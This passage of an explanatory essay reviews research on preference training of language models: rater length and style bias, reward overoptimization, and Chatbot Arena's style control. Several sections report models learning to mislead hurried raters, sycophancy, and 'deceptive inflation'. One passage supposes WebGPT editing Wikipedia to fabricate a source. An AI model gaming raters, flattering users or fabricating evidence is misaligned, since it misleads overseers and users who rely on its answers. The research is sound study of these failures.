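Leike himself gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than checking whether a given signature is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the bottle, and he notes that low-quality products often flood such markets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

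In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the claim that checking is generally easier than generating. He thinks the intuition comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. NP includes many familiar puzzles, such as Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but is quick to check once the grid is finished.

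His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops, which is trivial to do but can be impossible to check. A program that prints one word and ends is enough, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

The judge can refuse to accept a confusing program and ask for one that clearly stops, just as people who delegate work often ask for an explanation or a simpler version. This works as long as the judge can recognize what is confusing. It works less well when the author has a reason to hide a flaw, because the flaw may then be in a part that looks simple.

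What the judge is looking for also matters. A competent programmer can usually confirm a bug that someone points out, but confirming that a program has no bugs is much harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the code for a site like Instagram takes a team many years to write, while anyone can quickly check whether the site is working. But a visitor who sees the photos load still doesn't know whether the site keeps passwords safe.

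In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this disagreement explains most of the difference between his views on AI and those of Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the 2020 summarization study. Wentworth argues that if checking solutions is generally easy, people can in principle delegate almost anything.

For preference training, each side is right about some tasks. Raters only have to pick the better of two texts more often than not, without certifying that either is free of errors, which is much easier than the task in Wentworth's example. Leike's claim holds for a short summary that a rater can compare with the original post, for a request with clear instructions, and for code that comes with good tests. It also holds where the reader's taste is the standard, as with a joke or a bedtime story.

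Wentworth's objection applies when the important faults are hard to see. A rater can't easily tell whether a medical answer is safe or whether a long report leaves out a crucial fact, and checking may take nearly as much expertise as writing the text. Leike accepts that texts written to deceive a judge may be much harder to evaluate, and that rewriting code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it. Preference training can create a milder form of this problem without intent to deceive, because it also rewards text whose errors raters miss.

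### Why a simple judge can help train a complex writer

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the idea more precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A model can learn directly from human comparisons, as in direct preference optimization, or through a reward model that scores its new texts. The second route can't add any information about what people want, because the reward model is trained only on the comparisons and no person judges the new texts. The researchers proved that under idealized conditions the two routes lead to the same model.

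The researchers trained models in two ways on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. In the two-stage version, a model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the writing model then learned to favor the top summary over the bottom one. Both versions used the same human data, starting model and training method, but GPT-4o judged the two-stage version the winner more often. Its lead was about 10 to 12 points whether the researchers used all of the comparisons or only a fraction.

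One explanation is that a good rule for judging can be simpler than a good rule for writing, and that models learn simple rules from fewer examples. For example, you can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find a route you have to know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simpler rule first, and the search for a good way to write is then limited to those the reward model scores highly.

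Swamy and colleagues reasoned that if judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. They found that one much smaller than the model writing the summaries did nearly as well as one of the same size. They also looked for tasks where judging is no simpler than writing, since the two-stage method should lose its advantage there.

One such task was to write two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. The extra stage improved the win rate by about one point at most. The other task was to score well on a version of ROUGE. A perfect judge for this task would need the human reference summary for every post, and a model that had the reference could copy it. The extra stage brought no improvement on this task.

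These results are good evidence that the advantage depends on the task, but weaker evidence about human raters, because they concern what a neural network can learn easily, which may differ from what a person finds easy. The study also tests two ways of using the same comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people should spend their time comparing texts or writing better ones.

### Better judgments or better demonstrations?

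Sharma and colleagues tested whether better demonstrations could replace preference training, using AI systems in place of people. At the time, developers of open models often trained them first on demonstrations from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and then on choices between responses made by the stronger GPT-4. The models improved a lot in the second step, and developers credited the feedback. But the second step also introduced a stronger model, which could have written the demonstrations instead.

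The researchers tried both approaches on the same instructions with several starting models. In the feedback version, a model first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, and GPT-4 then judged pairs of responses to the rest. In the other version, the model imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them. For the final test, GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

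Feedback generally improved on imitating GPT-3.5, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every starting model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude, Anthropic's model, replaced GPT-4. The setup even favored feedback, because the same AI judged the responses in training and in the final test.

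The researchers illustrate a likely reason with a simulation in which a teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile of all possible answers and a student's around the 40th. Feedback helps the student choose among its own answers, but few of those are as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher works better than learning from feedback. In the earlier calculation, having a mediocre judge pick from 64 drafts improved the result by about 1.2 standard deviations. If the teacher's answers are 2 standard deviations better than the student's, that gain still leaves the student about 0.8 behind.

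Sharma and colleagues warn against extending this result to human feedback. People who write demonstrations in bulk may have neither the knowledge nor the incentive to write detailed answers, even if they prefer such answers when they read them. People can also usually compare responses faster than they can write one, although comparing can take an AI judge more computation than writing because it has to process two full responses before it chooses.

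The earlier results with human demonstrations fit this, since one model learned little from hired annotators' summaries and another learned a great deal from acclaimed authors' complete works.

Demonstrations are a strong option when a source much better than the model can supply enough of them. GPT-4 could supply them for smaller models, but it had already had preference training. When the aim is to surpass the best writers available, there are no better examples to imitate, so judgments of the model's own attempts become more valuable.

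### What happens to errors that raters cannot see

The selection example treats quality as one thing, but raters judge some parts of it better than others. Suppose a draft's clarity and accuracy are independent and raters can judge only clarity, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with clarity and 0 with accuracy. The highest-scoring of 64 drafts will, on average, be about 1.2 standard deviations clearer than a typical draft but no more accurate.

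If raters slightly prefer confident mistakes to careful answers, so that their ratings have a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy, the chosen draft will be just as clear as before but about 0.2 standard deviations less accurate than average. Choosing from more drafts would make the chosen one even clearer and even less accurate. Asking more raters would not help if they all share the preference.

A model might still learn the right lesson from the cases its raters judged correctly and apply it to the cases they got wrong. Researchers study this possibility as weak-to-strong generalization. But the model's win rate among those raters would be high either way, because they would be comparing the texts on clarity.

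## How much of the preference is for length and style?

Extra length explains about a quarter of the larger 2020 summarization model's lead over Reddit users. In other experiments, it explains from almost none to most of a model's advantage. An assertive tone can also make raters miss errors. But a longer or clearer text can be better, so not all of this is bias.

### Comparing summaries at equal length

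The 2020 feedback models learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit users had, because raters tended to prefer them within the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It predicted each choice from the source of each summary and the ratio of their lengths:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B)).

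Here s is a single number for each source, such as the larger feedback model or the Reddit users, and c measures how strongly raters favor extra length. When the two lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero, so the last term disappears. The formula then estimates the win rate the model would have if its summaries were as long as the human ones.

This lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. The estimate of a quarter comes from converting win rates to reward scores, where a 70% win rate is a lead of 0.85 points and a 65% win rate is a lead of 0.62. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the larger feedback model and the imitation model of the same size. In a plot of quality against length, the feedback model scored higher than both the imitation model and the human references at every length.

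The regression can correct too much or too little. If the model's summaries were longer because they covered more of the post, adjusting for length also removes some of the advantage they gained from coverage that readers wanted. But the regression leaves in any advantage from tone or polish.

The reward model favored length more than the raters did. One test compared existing summaries with versions that raters had edited to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 66.0% for the reward model.) When the edit made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%. Because training follows the reward model's scores, a mild preference for length among raters can become a stronger one in the finished model.

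### What a shared bias does to a win rate

Suppose that the score raters give a text is the sum of its quality and its appeal, where appeal is whatever they mistake for quality:

score = quality + appeal.

Suppose also that quality and appeal vary independently across a model's drafts, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 2, and quality supplies half of it. For a draft that scores s points above average,

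expected quality = s × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(appeal)) = s / 2.

The highest-scoring of 64 drafts is again about 2.34 standard deviations above average. One standard deviation of the score is now √2, or about 1.41 points, so this draft scores about 3.3 points above average, with about 1.65 points from quality and 1.65 from appeal.

If the same raters then evaluate the chosen draft, they record the full 3.3 points because they repeat the mistake they made in training. They would prefer it to a fresh draft about 98% of the time, but it would actually be better about 90% of the time.

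Quality and appeal often rise together, as when a longer summary covers more. Selection then brings more of both, but if they vary equally, quality still makes up half of the gain. Its share is smaller when quality varies less than appeal. If the standard deviation of quality across a model's drafts falls to 0.5 while that of appeal stays at 1, quality makes up only 0.25 / 1.25, or a fifth, of the gain. Appeal may therefore matter more as models improve and few of their drafts are bad.

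Unlike the models, the human writers in these experiments were not trained on raters' choices. If a model has learned to appeal to raters through length or style, a comparison with these writers counts that appeal as better writing. The appeal alone could explain a lead as small as WebGPT's, whose answers were preferred to its human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

### Training a model to write longer answers

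In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from length. They trained Llama 7B models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons from WebGPT, technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and conversations in which a model had deliberately written one better and one worse reply.

The researchers sorted answers into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens, and checked how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. For the win rates below, OpenAI models imitating human raters compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

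| Preference data | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain left at similar length | Win rate with the usual reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that did not measure quality did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because the WebGPT answers became so much longer during training that few from before and after had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the gain was much smaller, and 15% of it remained.

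But length alone did not determine the simulated raters' preferences. Singhal and colleagues took eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on the length-only reward, yet they won only 48% of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary answers. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged the length-trained model from repetitive padding, so it had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively. Without that penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell from 56% to 53%.

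Raters in the WebGPT data chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most comparisons, and its confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even when they were wrong.

Balancing the training data can sometimes prevent this. On Stack Exchange, the researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred than shorter ones. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat those of the model trained on the unbalanced data 57% of the time. On the WebGPT data, however, balancing produced a reward model barely better than chance.

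These results show that a model can score higher on this kind of test without learning much about what makes an answer good. They don't show that length explains the original WebGPT's lead over its demonstrators, because these models were small and their reward models were fairly weak.

### Confident and agreeable answers

An assertive tone can distort ratings more than length can because it affects whether raters notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

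Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were looking for, but random carelessness does not easily explain why the crowdworkers' errors varied with tone.

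Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the more assured tone of good answers may be justified. Factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

A reader's general impression of a text can also affect how they judge its particular faults. To test attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

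The study also found that crowdworkers preferred the models' texts to the human-written texts in the datasets, which included professionally written news summaries. The researchers varied the tone of the models' texts but not the human ones, so they could not tell how much of this preference came from tone.

"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" found some signs that preference training makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But the two models differed in many other ways, and both had learned from preferences in some form. Two of the paper's three authors also worked at Cohere.

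Answers can also appeal to raters by agreeing with the user, a habit called sycophancy. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of it by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and others, which found that optimizing a model for preferences can make it less truthful. (A different Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with better demonstrations.) Raters have trouble noticing this bias because an answer that repeats their own mistake looks correct to them. Although raters hold different mistaken beliefs, a model can learn from all of them that agreeing earns higher ratings.

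### Adjusting the votes on Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena may favor long or neatly formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced "style control" in August 2024 to separate the effect of style from that of substance. The method extends the regression from the summarization study. It predicts each vote from the two models' scores and the differences between their answers in length and number of headings, bold passages and list items. The adjusted ranking uses the models' scores with the estimated effect of these differences removed.

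Style control makes the ranking fairer, but it also changes what the ranking measures. A recipe with numbered steps is easier to follow than the same recipe in one paragraph, and style control removes some of the credit for that.

The method also can adjust only for features that someone has thought to count. Newer models began to sound more emotionally expressive, so Chen, Chiang and colleagues added a similar control for sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The site, now called Arena, publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can audit the rankings, according to the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

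### Changing the length in an experiment

An adjustment like this has to use whatever texts people happened to compare, but an experiment can change the length on purpose. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate documents for 30 legal tasks. Practicing lawyers compared pairs of these documents and chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the one meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers could have preferred it for its length.

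Twelve of the lawyers returned for a second test on 300 pairs. The researchers kept each excellent document but replaced the weaker one, which had been shorter, with a new version that was longer than the excellent one by the same amount. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new version would have about 2,600. On these pairs, the excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% in the first test to 43.7% in the second.

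If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else about the comparison changed, then length added half of the drop, or 13.3 points, to the original win rate. The win rate at equal length would then be 57%, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few lawyers. By the researchers' intervals, factors other than length could account for 6% to 57% of the advantage.

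The result doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis and been better than the documents they replaced. In the original test, the size of the length gap also made little difference. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the better document about 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have cared less about length, or they may not have valued what the instructions described as excellent.

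Length matters far less in some other recent work. *SAGA* (2026) describes a way of training models to write Icelandic and Danish, with a reward that could have encouraged longer sentences. Native speakers preferred the trained model's Icelandic text to the original model's in 78% of judgments, excluding ties, and in 77% when the trained model's text was the same length or shorter. For Danish, the figures were 70% and 76%. Only 19 Icelandic and 14 Danish pairs met the length condition, but there is no sign in them that length drove the preference.

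Developers now also try to train reward models not to favor length, but this can make the models favor short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favored long answers, while some newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a correct one.

### When a language model is the judge

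Replacing human raters with a language model can reverse the result. Laurito and colleagues (2025) compared human and model-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models each wrote descriptions, then chose between a human description and a model's. Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for models and 29% for people.

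People preferred the human-written product descriptions, while model judges preferred the model-written ones. This is a reason for caution about the GPT-4 win rates in *Direct Preference Optimization*, although model judges do not always prefer model text, as the role-play study showed.

One possible explanation is that each model recognizes and favors its own writing. Żatuchin tested this by comparing how often models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose other models' descriptions, adjusting for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked model text in general. Models favored their own writing by 1.3 percentage points on products and 5.4 on films, and slightly disfavored it on papers. The overall difference was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

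The models therefore seem to share a preference, and a judge from a different company would not have removed the bias. Żatuchin cites evidence that model judges give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it, which could explain the shared preference. Other studies he cites found that judges favored related models by 3 to 12 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question is relevant to its business, but he used Laurito and colleagues' public data.

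Model judges can also favor longer answers more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages. When people called a comparison a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them slightly less than people did.

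AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses model judges, corrects for length with another regression. As *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) explains, the regression predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and AlpacaEval then sets the length difference to zero. The modeled effect of length levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. On translations, the correction changed win rates by only one or two points, probably because the original text largely determines how long a translation should be.

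### Telling merit from bias

The main reply is that readers may have good reasons to want longer and clearer texts. The extra details in the model's summary of the first-date post, for example, would help someone giving advice, and a legal memo needs extra words to cover an unusual case. Style can help too. Experts in Miletić and Falk's study found GPT-3.5's edited passages clearer than the originals, although the content was much the same and such editing tends to introduce longer and more complex words. If readers do understand a text better, its clarity is part of its quality.

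But a rating of clarity can itself be mistaken, so a study has to measure something other than the rating. One way is to change a summary's style without changing its substance. If raters prefer a summary after someone pads it with words that add no information, they are showing a bias. If they prefer a longer summary only when the extra words add something useful, they are probably rewarding the content. The shortening edits in the summarization study were a test of this kind, since a person made each one to improve the summary.

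Another way is to compare preferences with known answers. Żatuchin describes two 2025 studies of judges that prefer their own model's answers. One found that most of this preference is justified for strong judges on tasks with checkable answers, because the answers they prefer are correct. In the other, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the preference by a third to a half, which suggests that style accounted for that part.

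Researchers could also give some people the model's summary of a post and others the human-written one, then ask both groups what had happened and what the post's writer wanted to know. If readers of the model's summary answered more questions correctly, its extra length would have helped them understand the post. If they felt better informed but didn't answer more questions correctly, the higher rating would have come from the summary's appeal.

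## What happens when raters cannot easily check the answer?

Summaries are among the easiest texts to check. In the 2020 summarization study, raters had the original Reddit post beside the summary, so they could quickly check any claim they doubted.

Answers to most tasks are harder to check. A program, for example, can handle every input a rater tries and still fail on others. When checking takes more time or knowledge than raters have, training on their choices can make them approve of a model's answers more often without making the answers correct more often. The best-known measurement of this effect dates from 2024, and part of it has since drawn serious criticism.

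### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with answer keys, so they could check whether raters' judgments were right. The first, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second, APPS, consists of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests for its problem.

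The models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate good answers and then applied reinforcement learning. They did this twice for the reading questions, once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests they wrote themselves, 2.4 on average.

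For 250 questions per task, the researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, they recruited ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. No rater knew which model had produced an output or saw the same question twice, and the researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts.

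| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

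Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in the later figures is not due to harder questions.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. But the raters struggled from the start because they had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens. That is about 3,800 words, which takes around 16 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

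Carelessness does not explain the increase in raters' error rates. On the reading questions, raters used the full three minutes for both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the later version's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten students, so a few gullible people do not explain the increase either.

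Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding actual correctness, using the answer key for the reading questions and the full set of tests for the programs. People then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time the models got more answers right, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to explain them better, and raters often marked that they were unsure. A developer comparing these models by approval alone would have preferred the ones that had not become more accurate.

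### Problems with the reading experiment

The reading results are weaker evidence about ordinary preference training than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), who had set out to build on the experiment, report that its training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. According to a check with GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage.

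A model in this position has almost no way to learn which answer is right, so it can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. The model also showed other signs of not really reading. Before reinforcement learning, it chose option B 88.5% of the time, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed these problems for the version that used general votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

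Another run used the newer model and the new prompts but again left out part of the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline seems to have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

In the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers reply that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second argument has some force, because they wanted to study hurried judgment. But a hurried person can still check part of a passage, while this reward model could check none of it. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

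Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. They also looked at the code for the programming experiment, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore less in doubt than the reading results, although it comes from ten students and a reward the researchers wrote by hand.

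The human measurements still stand. People who judged these outputs made more mistakes after the models' training and accepted more wrong answers. But it is uncertain how often normal training leads to outputs like these. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already happened in products that learned from their users' feedback.

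Some limits would remain even if the code had been perfect. The models were small and are now old. Raters worked under tight time limits and gave only a right-or-wrong verdict and a confidence level. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to find, so the effect could be larger or smaller today.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Overoptimization can look similar because a model's reward also rises while its answers stop improving. However, it has a different cause, and raters judge the resulting answers differently.

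Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an early version of their reward model, with training that ranged from light to very heavy. Raters compared each summarizer's output with summaries written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries. As training got heavier, raters' preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with raters' preferences, meaning that raters tended to dislike the summaries it scored highly.

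One of these summarizers had reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the largest summarizer in the main experiment. For a 48-token summary, a divergence of 14 means that training made each token the model writes about 1.3 times as likely, on average, while a divergence of 250 means about 180 times as likely. Summaries at a divergence of 250 are unlike anything in the comparisons the reward model learned from, so its scores for them are a poor measure of their quality.

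Lambert describes this as a recurring pattern in RLHF, in training runs that look healthy to anyone who watches only the reward.

Mapping the curve in detail would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled the better text in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a language model against each one. They could check every step against the gold model without collecting more human ratings.

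Simple formulas fit the results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score is

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement runs out. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to about 1,400 drafts. Choosing from more drafts than that would give worse texts on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000.

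Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but each model's quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

In these experiments, the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against drifting too far, let the model reach a higher reward score at a given distance, but not a higher gold score. Its effect on real quality was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

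The fall in quality also shows that the reward model's errors are worse than random noise. In the earlier calculation, where raters' scores were the sum of quality and appeal, choosing higher-scoring texts always improved quality, though by less than the scores rose. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a similar model, so such simple noise cannot explain why quality peaks and then falls. A likely reason is that reward models make their biggest mistakes on unusual texts, which heavy optimization finds.

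Methods such as direct preference optimization drop the separate reward model, but this does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

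### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers. Even someone who used the comparisons perfectly could do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Separately, a model that moves a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. The tighter of these limits applies. If every answer in the comparisons is relevant to the prompt at hand,

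average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M))).

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5, and so raises the limit by only about 38%. The result also implies that training should let the KL divergence grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Stopping well short of that wastes some of the data, and going well beyond it risks overoptimization.

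Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The reward models were smaller, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fit well when the researchers added noise to the choices.

### Two kinds of error

Both of these studies replaced raters with a reward model whose verdict was correct by definition. This is a sensible way to study overoptimization, but it means that neither study could detect mistakes by the raters themselves. Preference training can go wrong at either of two points:

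- **The reward model misreads the raters.** It gives a high score to a text that they would dislike if they saw it. The heavily trained summarizers of 2020 are an example.
- **The raters misread the text.** The reward model predicts their choices correctly, but they prefer an answer that is wrong. The programs in the 2024 experiment are an example.

| What happens in training | Reward score | Win rate among raters | Correctness |
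|---|---|---|---|
| Training works as intended | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The reward model misreads the raters | Rises | Stalls or falls | Usually stalls or falls |
| The raters misread the text | Rises | Rises | Stalls or falls |

New human ratings can reveal the first error, because raters dislike the texts that the reward model overrates, but not the second, because the new raters make the same mistake as the original ones. Without an independent check of correctness, the results in the table look the same whether training worked or exploited raters' mistakes. For example, WebGPT's narrow win over its demonstrators is good evidence that its reward model was not badly wrong about what raters preferred, but much weaker evidence that its answers were true.

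In the programming experiment, the stand-in reward was based on passing the two simplest tests. It predicted raters' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The reward's correlation with the verdicts was nearly as high as the correlation between one rater and another, which was 0.63.

Collecting more comparisons reduces the first error because the reward model gets better at predicting raters. It does not reduce the second error and could even increase it, because a more accurate reward model also learns more exactly which mistakes raters let through. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a summary of a theoretical paper, describes the result as "deceptive inflation", in which a system's performance looks better than it is. The paper proposes modeling what the human evaluators believe and accounting for this when learning from their choices.

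Whether a flaw reflects the reward model's error or the rater's depends on who is rating. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way for creative writing often add a long explanation of how well their text meets the request, even when it does not. A reader with time to compare the text with the request would reject it, so a reward model that scores it highly has incorrectly predicted that reader's judgment. If a hurried reader believes the explanation, the error is the reader's, and the model's win rate goes up.

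### Helping raters check

WebGPT addressed this problem by citing sources. A rater who would need hours to establish whether a claim is true can often tell within minutes whether a quoted passage supports it. Raters also agree more often because the question is clearer, and readers can check the sources themselves.

Nakano and colleagues warn that references are "far from a panacea". Their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references give a one-sided picture of the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may trust it too much.

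The WebGPT paper also describes a more extreme case, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own claim. If the model did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably reward it. The paper considers this risk very low for WebGPT because it could not fill in forms.

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy, and it should work for some tasks. The correct answers to the QuALITY questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers can get them right. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their results don't show how fast errors would fall with more of either. Reading time also adds up over a large dataset. If each of the 64,832 comparisons from the 2020 summarization study had required 16 minutes of reading, the reading alone would have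 taken about 17,000 hours.

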